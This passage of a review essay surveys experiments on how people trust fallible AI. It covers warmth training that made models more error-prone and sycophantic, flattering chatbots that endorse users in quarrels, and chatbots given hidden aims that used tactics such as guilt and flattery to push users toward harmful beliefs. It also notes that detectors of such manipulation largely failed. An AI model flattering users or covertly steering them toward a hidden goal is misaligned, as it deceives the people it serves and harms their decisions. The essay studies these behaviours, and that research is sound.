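Reversed scores were much harder to learn. In the group that saw them, 44% of participants were still at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Judging by the model's estimates, these low-accuracy participants had learned to ignore the score (average w of 0.01), while the successful learners had learned to read it backwards (−2.15).

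The experiment shows what people can learn under very favourable conditions. Someone who used the scores perfectly would have been right 97% of the time, and real confidence scores are rarely that informative. Everyday users also seldom find out within a second whether an answer was right.

### Instructions to stay sceptical

*Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) tested whether people can be on their guard from the start, with 131 people in four versions of an experiment. Participants sorted 216 images, either geometric shapes by type or pictures into real and AI-generated. They did this once alone and once with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, and finally returned to 90%.

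The researchers told all participants that the AI was good but could make mistakes. They also told half of them that they should remain cautious and that human intuition is a useful indicator of errors that are not obvious, which comes close to telling them to heed a bad feeling.

The sceptical instruction slightly reduced the benefit of correct advice and gave little or no protection from incorrect advice. Correct advice raised participants' d′ by about 1.4 with the instruction and 1.5 without it, a small but reliable difference. Incorrect advice lowered d′ by 0.64 with the instruction and 0.68 without it, which was not a reliable difference. The pattern varied across the four versions, and one showed a benefit from the instruction.

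Participants noticed when the advice got worse, reporting slightly less trust and slightly more distrust after the bad stretch than before it. (The paper's abstract gives the opposite direction, apparently by mistake.) But they performed no better afterward, with a d′ of about 2.0 both times, so encountering many errors had not taught them to handle the remaining ones.

People who reported more distrust lost less from wrong advice but also gained less from right advice. Because the researchers asked directly how much people distrusted the advice, this is some of the clearest evidence that distrust can work as a response bias. But they asked about the advice as a whole, and ratings of each piece might have shown that people distrusted wrong advice more than right advice.

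The timing of the instruction may also matter. *Interacting with fallible AI* cites an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer reduced over-reliance, and suggests the disclaimer may have worked because it stayed on screen throughout.

### Confident accusations of lying

Distrust can also depend on what the system concludes. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written statements, such as an account of a car accident, were true. Each statement appeared beside a verdict from an invented AI lie detector, on a scale from certain lie to certain truth. The researchers told some participants that the detector was 54% accurate and others that it was 89% accurate, and made its verdicts match those rates.

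Participants also rated the statements on the same scale, which Loconte and colleagues converted to 0 to 100. People rated statements 19.4 points more truthful than the detector did when it labeled them lies, but only 5.3 points less truthful when it labeled them true. The gap between people's ratings and the detector's grew with the detector's confidence that a statement was a lie.

Loconte and colleagues interpret this as growing resistance to confident accusations, but constant distrust could produce much the same result. Someone who ignores the detector and rates every statement 65 is 20 points away from a hesitant accusation of 45 and 60 points away from a confident one of 5, even though its confidence had no effect on them. A better test would record people's verdicts before and after the advice, as Küper and colleagues did, and calculate what fraction of the distance to the advice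 they moved.

The evidence for a loss of accuracy is stronger. The better detector had an AUC of 0.90 on its own, but people who used it reached only 0.76. Reluctance to accuse anyone cannot fully explain this, because adding the same number of points to all the detector's ratings would have left the order of the statements, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. People must also have changed the order, mostly for the worse. People who used the weaker detector reached 0.57, which was not reliably different from the detector's own 0.54.

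Participants adjusted only slightly for the stated accuracy. They departed from the weaker detector's accusations by 21.8 points and from the stronger one's by 17.0, although the weaker one was barely better than chance. Overconfidence may be part of the reason, since people who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies departed further from its verdicts (correlation of 0.34).

### When distrust learns and when it only shifts

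Someone who knows a system's error rate but can't tell which of its answers are wrong can only decide whether the system is worth using. Küper and colleagues' AI was right on 79% of the images, and the dermatologists alone on about 63%. A doctor who followed the AI on a random half of the images would be right about 71% of the time, less often than one who always followed it, and more distrust would lower the figure further.

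Distrust can track error more closely if people can see some difference between right and wrong answers and get feedback on which were which. Li and Steyvers' participants had both. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, people saw the outcomes and bid less as errors increased, but the average bids measure only their overall willingness to use the tool. The sceptical instruction gave people no new cue or feedback, and it mainly reduced the benefit of good advice.

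*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI, only ten of which gave participants feedback by telling them the correct answers as they went along. It compared each human–AI team with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. Teams did clearly worse when people received explanations from the AI but no feedback (g = −0.31, where g is a standardised difference like d). They tended to do better with both explanations and feedback (g = 0.30), although the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. People may be able to use the cues in explanations only once they have learned which ones to believe. However, none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could be responsible.

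Feedback does not always overcome a system's influence. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports experiments in which physicians could see how patients fared with or without a treatment, but struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI's suggestions. They probably assumed the AI had already passed its tests, which may have made them slow to believe the outcomes.

People also use cues that carry no information about whether the AI is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that assessed each car's photographs and its technical specifications. The researchers set the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. People followed the advice more when shown that the assessments agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong, but being shown a disagreement did not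 change their decisions.

Agreement between separate AI systems can mislead in a similar way. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, AI advice led teams to abandon a correct answer 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

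## Experiments with warm and flattering chatbots

The chatbot that recommended travel insurance ended by wishing the man good snow, which many people would find reassuring. If friendly chatbots tend to be accurate, feeling reassured is evidence that an answer is sound, and feeling uneasy at a blunt answer is evidence that it isn't. To test whether friendliness and accuracy go together, researchers have to measure them separately.

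Warmth describes a chatbot's tone, while sycophancy describes what it agrees with. A warm chatbot can kindly tell a man that his insurance policy does not cover skiing away from the marked runs, and a curt one can wrongly say that it does because he seems to want that answer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that researchers define sycophancy differently. Some count agreement with false claims. Others count endorsing the user's behaviour in a quarrel or accepting the user's account of a problem without question, neither of which need involve a factual error.

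### Training a model to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether making a model friendlier makes it less accurate. They trained five models as follows:

1. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies.
2. They had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer style, with more empathy, informality and validation, but the same meaning and facts.
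3. They trained each model on the rewritten replies, which made it more likely to answer in that style.
4. They kept the version of each model that had gone through the data twice, because warmth levelled off after that.

Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer. The models were two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o, all now superseded.

The researchers then gave each original model and its warm version four sets of questions, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. On average, the warm versions were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often. The increase ranged from 4.9 points for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine, while the originals' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average for any of the four sets.)

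The gap changed when the researchers added remarks to the questions, such as a statement that the user felt sad or believed a wrong answer.

| User's message | Extra errors by warm versions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

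In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.4 points to 7.0. The most useful check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates were between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than those of the originals. Merely instructing models to be warm also tended to reduce accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

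The main result has changed little since *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) first reported it. The published version adds GPT-4o to the cold-style check. Cold models make significantly fewer errors than warm ones in 79% of the conditions tested, down from about 90% in the earlier version.

The rewriting step may be a weakness. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve the facts, but they compared only 50 of its rewrites with the originals. If GPT-4o softened corrections as well as tone, the models trained on its rewrites may have learned to avoid contradicting people. In that case, a developer might avoid much of the increase in errors by training a model on warm but firm corrections.

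The experiment shows that this kind of training causes errors in a given model. It does not show that warm chatbots are generally less accurate than cold ones, which is what someone choosing between chatbots would need to know. To take invented figures, suppose warmth training raises the error rate of one developer's model from 5% to 12%, while a rival's weaker model, with no such training, has an error rate of 20%. The warm chatbot is still more accurate, even though the training made it worse. If the developers with the best models also work hardest on making them pleasant, warmer chatbots will tend to be more accurate across the market.

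Warmth is a weak sign of error, even when a model is compared with its own warm version. Suppose each gives 100 answers, and the original gets 20 wrong and the warm version 27. Someone who distrusts every warm answer catches 27 of the 47 errors but also rejects 73 of the 153 right answers, for a d′ of only about 0.25. If the warm version sounds equally warm when it is right and when it is wrong, its tone doesn't help someone who uses only that version to spot errors.

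### Flattery and trust

Ibrahim and colleagues measured errors but not whether users trusted the warm versions more. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured trust in sycophantic chatbots in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first checked how common sycophancy was in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers collected posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing ones where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

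In two experiments, about 1,600 Americans imagined having written one of these posts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what the poster had done. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

An October 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reported the live experiment and one of the imagined ones. In both, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. In the other imagined experiment, which the researchers added later, the difference in quality ratings was larger, at up to 15%.

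In the live experiment, sycophantic replies also made participants feel 25% more in the right about the conflict and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts, where participants felt 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read an endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read criticism.

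It is hard to say how much of the extra trust came from flattery, because the experiments compared endorsement with criticism. Some of the difference may come from people trusting a chatbot less because it criticised them. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, and they report that people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody had independently judged the real conflicts, so some participants may have deserved the endorsement. In the imagined conflicts, which did come with a verdict, participants placed more trust in the reply that contradicted the verdict.

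Distrusting a reply because it came from an AI gave participants little protection against flattery. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI rated the reply's integrity 1.09 points lower on a seven-point scale, but the researchers detected no reduction in how much a reply endorsing their side swayed their view of the conflict. Participants often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

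If people rate flattery highly, training on their ratings will tend to produce more of it, as the selection argument predicts. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely example, a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI attributed the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

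### Approval and accuracy in everyday tasks

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four personas of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed the "objective" persona to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. The "soft" sycophantic persona avoided direct criticism, and the "hard" one put agreement before the facts. The baseline had no such instructions.

| Persona | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy after pressure from the user |
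|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% |
| Baseline | 54% | 60% |
| Soft sycophantic | 54% | 45% |
| Hard sycophantic | 54% | 9% |

The two columns come from different sets of questions, so results can only be compared within a column. In the pressure test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer. The personas had about the same level of knowledge, but some gave up correct answers far more readily than others.

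Two hundred people then each talked with one of the personas about policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. They rated the objective persona 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the hard sycophantic one 4.47. The objective persona also scored lower than the baseline for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26).

So the persona that best withstood pressure received the worst ratings. The policy questions had no correct answers, so these ratings do not mean that people preferred wrong ones. The instructions changed the personas' tone as well as their readiness to agree, so people may have disliked how the objective persona disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Someone who asks neutral questions and never argues would lose almost nothing by choosing whichever persona they like best.

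Participants did not rate either sycophantic persona significantly higher than the baseline, which was already quite agreeable. But they did not rate the hard persona lower either, so their ratings gave no sign that it would abandon almost any correct answer under pressure.

The objective persona was more likely than the baseline to make people less sure of their opinions (13.9% of discussions versus 3.6%), but it did not change those opinions significantly more often. In a separate experiment, 198 people got feedback on two emails from the personas. Their writing improved by 0.34 points out of 5 with the objective persona and 0.24 with the hard sycophantic one. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly, perhaps because an honest critic has little to add to a simple email such as a complaint about headphones.

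### Warmth, checking and persuasion

Two studies from May 2026 tested how a chatbot's warmth affects users when the content stays the same. In the first, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six obscure multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot suggested three right answers and three wrong ones, and participants could look things up. For some participants, the chatbot answered in a warm style, starting with "Amazing question!" and using emojis throughout.

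Warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with a wrong answer (p = 0.030). It increased the odds of agreeing with a right answer almost as much, by a factor of about 1.9, though that result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Together, these results suggest a response bias, in which warmth makes people more willing to accept whatever answer the chatbot gives. Warmth had no reliable effect on how many questions people got right, possibly because there were four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

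Warmth also had no reliable effect on whether people checked an answer, and neither did the answer being wrong. If wrong answers had caused even vague doubt, people should have checked them more often. Instead, 82 participants consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants who trusted chatbots less were more likely to check, but they reported their trust after the task, and the task may have influenced that trust.

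Participants also rated how hard each question was for the chatbot, which is a rough measure of suspicion about a particular answer. People who rated a question as hard were much more likely to reject the chatbot's answer, but this link was nearly as strong for right answers as for wrong ones.

In the second study, *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) found that warmth could make a chatbot less persuasive. They told 407 people in the United Kingdom about a fictional city whose experts recommended setting aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier. A chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Its warm version praised the participant's questions and added emojis.

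When the chatbot was warm, it reduced people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale. That difference disappeared when the chatbot also tailored its explanations to the person's work or hobbies. Warmth had no detectable effect on trust or decisions. With every version of the chatbot, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

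Participants may have seen the praise as an attempt to persuade them, though the researchers did not test this. They also rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm (4.49 out of 7), so emojis may have made the chatbot seem less serious without adding much warmth. The scenario had no right answer, so the result does not show that warmth protected anyone from error. It does count against assuming that a friendlier chatbot will always be more persuasive.

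### Unease at being agreed with

A chatbot's agreement is evidence that a user is right only if the chatbot agrees more often with users who are right than with users who are wrong. As with AI labels, Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence.

Suppose a chatbot supports 51% of people who are in the wrong, as in Cheng and colleagues' Reddit test, and 90% of people who are in the right, which is an invented figure. It is then about 1.8 times as likely to support someone who is in the right, so a user who was 50% confident of being in the right should become only 64% confident after receiving its support. If the chatbot supports everybody, the user should stay at 50%.

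People's unease would be well placed if they felt it more with a chatbot that agrees with everyone than with a more selective one. It would be more useful still if they felt it when a chatbot was wrong to agree with them but not when it was right to. Someone who feels uneasy whenever a chatbot agrees with them merely has a response bias against pleasant answers.

Some people do report this kind of unease. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes one user from online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy: "It's really annoying, and I can't trust its evaluation". About 1.3% of the discussions described a loss of trust, and 9.5% raised serious concerns, such as chatbots validating harmful thoughts. Other users welcomed the affirmation. People who never noticed any sycophancy would have had no reason to join these discussions.

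In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) provide the closest thing to a test. They had people read conversations in which a chatbot either flattered a user or challenged the user's views. Readers easily told the two apart (d = 2.32). In two samples of nearly 300 people each, readers trusted a chatbot less the more it seemed to fawn, for example by flattering excessively (r = −0.26 and −0.34). But their trust was unrelated to how uncritically it agreed (r = −0.01 and 0.02), and they trusted it more if it seemed enthusiastic.

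The readers therefore distrusted the chatbot's flattering manner rather than its agreement, though the agreement is what can mislead. They would not have distrusted a chatbot that calmly agreed with everything. They were also judging flattery aimed at someone else, which is probably easier to notice than flattery aimed at oneself.

One of Cheng and colleagues' results fits this pattern. Endorsement raised people's trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.57 points less when the reply was warm and humanlike than when it was machine-like. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that people may suspect flattery more easily when it sounds friendly.

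Bo and colleagues tested a chatbot that agreed with users without fawning over them, on a task with known errors. Twenty-four students who were new to machine learning each tried to fix two faulty programs, one with help from a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and the other with help from a chatbot that corrected them. The two chatbots behaved similarly when a student had no misconception. Students relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions with the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% with the other, and the programs they worked on with its help performed significantly worse. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. A study of 24 students could easily miss a moderate difference in ratings, but widespread unease should have come up in the interviews.

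None of these studies recorded both how uneasy people felt each time a chatbot agreed with them and whether they were right. But someone who has just heard from a chatbot that they were right in a quarrel can test that answer without relying on their unease, by opening a new conversation and describing the quarrel as the other person would. Naveed and Fain gave each persona the same conflicts as told by each side. The baseline told both sides that they were not at fault in 25% of conflicts, and the hard sycophantic persona did so in 63%.

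## Experiments with chatbots that have a hidden aim

A chatbot can flatter people into mistakes without anyone intending it to. The insurance chatbot is different because the company behind it earns an undisclosed commission on the policy it recommends. Several research teams have built chatbots with hidden aims and measured how much they change people's beliefs. It is harder to find out whether people feel manipulated.

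### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what somebody believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments at Google DeepMind. It defines manipulation more narrowly, as influence that deliberately bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which has an open goal and succeeds only if its evidence holds up when the person examines it.

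They argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it does not respect their ability to decide for themselves. If it succeeds, it can also leave them with a belief or purchase that harms them. So a user who recoils from a chatbot's guilt trip is reacting appropriately, even if she was never likely to give in.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) put more weight on concealment in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. In their framework, manipulation involves pursuing an undisclosed objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. The objective need not be bad, and some of the chatbots they built secretly steered people towards things like healthier ways of coping.

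Pressure and concealment do not always occur together. A charity's chatbot could say openly that it wants a donation and then make people feel guilty until they give one. The insurance reply put no pressure on the customer, but it hid the commission. A reader can feel uneasy about a guilt trip because it is in the text, whereas the customer could have suspected the commission only from something outside the text, such as knowing how insurance companies make money.

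### Warnings during a conversation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed evidence on trust in a manipulative chatbot, from an experiment with 488 Americans. Participants rated how strongly they believed eight statements on topics such as overwork and whether companies can be trusted with personal data. Each then picked a question from the topics on which their belief and confidence were lowest, and discussed it with a chatbot for seven to ten messages.

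The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had instructions to steer the participant towards a harmful aim without revealing it. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might encourage them to take big risks. Before each reply, the chatbot chose at most one of 17 tactics, such as flattery, guilt or an appeal to authority.

Of the participants, 250 saw what looked like an ordinary chat. The other 238 used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply had a tag below it naming the kind of pressure. Participants could click to highlight the relevant phrase and see the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

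| | No warnings | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the harmful belief (points out of 100) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| "Had good intentions" (1 to 7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Ethical (1 to 7) | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| Capable (1 to 7) | 5.09 | 4.09 |
| Advice was accurate (1 to 7) | 4.91 | 3.76 |
| Advice was biased (1 to 7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| Plan to act on some of the advice (1 to 7) | 4.24 | 3.23 |

Without warnings, people moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief and still leaned towards thinking that the chatbot meant well. They rated its advice slightly above the neutral point of 4 for bias, so they may have noticed that it was one-sided without suspecting a motive. A friend who is keen on the stock market can likewise give one-sided advice about savings and mean well.

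The warnings cut the shift by 78%, from 15.3 points to 3.3. The chatbot may not have caused all of the remaining 3.3 points. People chose among topics they had rated low, at about 36 out of 100 on average, and unusually low ratings tend to rise a little when people rate the same topic again. This would also account for a small part of the 15.3 points.

The experiment cannot show whether the unwarned group could sense manipulation, because nobody talked to an honest chatbot. The group gave the manipulative chatbot an average of 5.02 for good intentions, which is consistent with either some ability to sense manipulation or none. If an honest version had averaged 6.0 with the same spread of ratings, people's trust would have distinguished the two chatbots with a d′ of about 0.57. If the honest version had also averaged 5.02, their trust would not have distinguished the two at all.

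The low ratings in the warned group don't show that people sensed anything either, because the interface told them what the chatbot was doing. Every warning was also correct. An experiment that attached mistaken warnings to an honest chatbot's replies would show whether people examine tagged replies more closely or simply think worse of them, as they tend to do with AI labels.

Mistaken warnings would be common in practice. Smith and colleagues could tag replies confidently only because the chatbot recorded its choice of tactic before writing. When two of them labelled 100 replies by hand, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A language model's labels hardly matched theirs, with a kappa between 0.01 and 0.11. If researchers looking for manipulation disagree about where it is, an ordinary user is unlikely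 to sense it in individual replies.

Users might still have a vaguer sense that something is wrong. Before the main experiment, 12 people tried an early version of the interface and talked about it afterwards. One said the tags had put a name to "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". A feeling like that would be worth heeding, although this person described it after seeing the tags.

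The early chatbot was often so blunt that people recognised its intentions without help, so Smith and colleagues made it subtler for the main experiment. The unwarned group therefore trusted the chatbot partly because the researchers had removed what made the first users suspicious. A company that wanted to steer its customers would have good reason to do the same, and the selection argument implies that it could do so by accident.

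### Finding out afterwards

At the end, Smith and colleagues told everyone that the chatbot had used manipulative tactics and what its aim had been. The unwarned group's rating of the advice as biased rose from 4.30 to 5.28, and their intention to act on it fell from 4.24 to 3.63. The warned group still thought less of the advice, rating it 5.85 for bias and their intention to act on it 2.81. The groups' opinions of the advice therefore depended on when they had learned the facts about the chatbot, even though both now knew the same ones.

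The discovery also made people see other AI systems as less honest. The unwarned group's rating of how honest AI assistants in general are about what they are trying to do fell from 5.03 before the conversation to 4.52 afterwards, and the warned group's fell from 4.83 to 4.26. This may be a sensible update for someone who had never considered that a chatbot might have a hidden aim, but distrusting assistants in general doesn't help people tell an honest one from a manipulative one.

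### What uneasy users wrote

Smith and colleagues also sorted all 1,927 messages from the warned group by how people responded to the chatbot. About 40% showed no resistance, though this count includes messages people sent before the first warning. People argued with the substance of the advice in 28% of messages but challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. Only 1% expressed discomfort, and 5% expressed disbelief without taking a clear position.

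People who voiced discomfort, disbelief or anger in more of their messages moved less towards the harmful belief (r = −0.22). This is one of the few direct links in the literature between something like felt distrust and resistance to manipulation, but it has several possible explanations. Those people may have disliked the chatbot's suggestions from the start and been hard to persuade anyway. The chatbot was also instructed to back off when a participant resisted, so expressing unease may have worked by changing the chatbot's behaviour, which would not help against one that keeps pushing. And some of the discomfort was about things other than manipulation, such as privacy ("I fear that personal information will be kept and shared").

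Challenging the chatbot's motives was not reliably linked to which way beliefs moved (r = −0.08), but so few messages did this that the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Hidden aims and neutral advice

In Shen and colleagues' PUPPET experiment, 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. Some people talked to a neutral version, which was told to present balanced pros and cons and let them decide. Others talked to a version that had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial, and could choose among manipulative tactics.

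Harmful aims doubled the odds that a person moved towards the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01). If 40% of people would have moved that way anyway, doubling the odds would raise the figure to about 57%, which is a large effect but leaves many people unmoved.

The neutral chatbot changed beliefs very little, by an average of −0.5 points when it had information about the participant's background and values and 3.5 points when it did not. Merely talking to a chatbot for a few minutes is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 15.3-point shift in the DISARM experiment, although that experiment used a different model and a different way of choosing topics. Giving the manipulative chatbots personal information about participants did not make them more effective.

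After the conversation, participants rated from 1 to 7 how manipulative the chatbot had been, defined in the question as having a hidden incentive and pushing the person towards it. If people rated the harmful chatbot as more manipulative than the neutral one, they had some ability to sense manipulation, and the size of the gap would show how much. Shen and colleagues do not report the ratings for each kind of chatbot, but they have published their dataset, so others may be able to make the comparison.

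The chatbots with beneficial hidden aims would make that comparison more informative, because a person could be good at detecting a hidden aim but very bad at judging whether following the chatbot's advice would harm her. If she calls one of these chatbots manipulative, she is right that it has a hidden aim, but would be wrong to infer that its advice is bad for her. The questionnaire allowed for this with separate questions about whether the chatbot was pushing towards a harmful decision and whether it was pushing towards a beneficial one.

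In an earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues, published in 2025 and summarised by Shen and colleagues, people who talked to chatbots with hidden aims shifted towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. Chatbots given only a hidden aim were nearly as effective as those also given explicit psychological strategies. If chatbots can manipulate people almost as well without standard techniques, people who have learned to recognise those techniques may be less safe than they think.

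### Manipulative tactics and their success

Google DeepMind's experiments tested the connection between tactics and success on a much larger scale, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The nine experiments covered public policy, investment and health supplements separately in each country. Akbulut and colleagues gave the model Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as persuading the participant to oppose a policy or favour a risky fund. In one version, they also told the model to use manipulative cues. In the other, they gave it the goal but told it not to invent facts or deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI system.

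Akbulut and colleagues recorded whether people's existing views grew stronger, whether they changed sides, and whether they acted, for example by signing what they believed was a real petition or donating part of their bonus.

In the experiments on public policy, an automated judge searched the model's replies for eight kinds of cue, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and "othering" (portraying a group as outsiders or enemies). It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the version with explicit instructions and 8.8% from the version with only a goal. Both versions beat the information cards on most outcomes, but there was no reliable difference between them on any outcome, even though one used cues more than three times as often.

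The results for the other topics were less uniform. Explicit instructions to manipulate made people more likely to strengthen their existing views in the investment experiments and to change sides in the health experiments. But Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only for public policy, so it is unclear whether cues caused these differences.

People were less likely to move in the chatbot's direction if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs if it had maligned others or sown doubt about the person's surroundings. People may notice appeals to fear and guilt and resist them, in which case relying on unease would offer some protection. Or the model may have used these appeals when a conversation was already going badly. The correlations do not show which explanation is right, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons they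 made.

A hypothetical reader feels uneasy whenever a reply contains any of these eight cues, and only then. If cues occurred independently from reply to reply, a five-reply conversation would affect her as follows.

| Version of the chatbot | Replies with a cue | Five-reply conversations with at least one cue |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal and instructions to manipulate | 30.3% | 84% |
| Hidden goal only | 8.8% | 37% |

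She would feel nothing wrong in 63% of conversations with the chatbot that had only a goal. (In reality, cues probably cluster in certain conversations, so even more would have none.) But on questions of public policy, that chatbot changed people's minds about as often as the one that would alarm her in 84% of conversations. Her unease would track tactics perfectly but still be a mediocre guide to how likely a conversation is to move her towards somebody else's goal.

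A person who relies on these cues might also have false alarms. A doctor who tells a heavy smoker what is likely to happen to his lungs is appealing to fear, and is right to do so. Every chatbot in the DeepMind experiments had a hidden goal, so the experiments do not show how often honest chatbots use the same cues. If honest chatbots rarely do, a cue is still good evidence of a hidden aim, even though its absence is poor evidence of safety.

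Automated detectors have a similar problem. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o apply four existing methods for spotting manipulative, deceptive or persuasive language to all 1,035 PUPPET conversations. Eight of the nine resulting scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, had a correlation of 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in belief change.

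The comparison is a little unfair to the detectors because it counted shifts in either direction. If blatant flattery drove some people away from the chatbot's aim, their shifts would count the same as shifts toward it. Even so, the detectors' scores barely predicted who had shifted a lot.

Shen and colleagues gave language models the conversation and the person's initial rating and asked them to predict the final one. The predicted shifts correlated with the real shifts at between 0.38 and 0.46. Part of this success may come from the initial rating, since a person who starts at 10 has more room to rise than one who starts at 90. The rest presumably comes from information in the conversation that a list of tactics leaves out, such as how the person was responding.

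### AI labels and disclosed aims

Even if people do not reliably feel manipulated, making them more distrustful might still protect them. The simplest way to try this is with a label telling them that they are dealing with AI. Such labels often lower people's ratings of the content's accuracy, so they might also make it less persuasive.

Labelling a message as AI-written does not seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 1,601 American participants became an average of 9.74 points more supportive of a policy, on a 100-point scale, after reading a message in favour of it. Support rose about as much among those told that AI had written the message as among those who saw no label. The estimated difference was 0.11 points, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96.

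Those messages were static texts. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested labels in live conversations with 1,500 British adults. The experiment ran in late July 2026, days before the European Union began requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI. Each participant exchanged two to six rounds of messages with GPT-5.6-terra about one of 60 policies, chosen because earlier research had found people relatively easy to persuade about them. The chatbot had instructions to persuade participants with facts and evidence, and not to tell them that it was trying to.

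One group saw no label. Another saw a notice before the chat, and a banner throughout, saying that they were talking to an AI chatbot. The third group saw the same notice, but it also said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted the instructions word for word, including the one to conceal its purpose.

| Information shown | Shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
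|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and persuasive aim | 6.3 |

The AI label made practically no difference, and the results rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Disclosing the aim cut persuasion by about half. After statistical adjustment, persuasion was 6.8 points lower than with the AI label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3), and the estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies.

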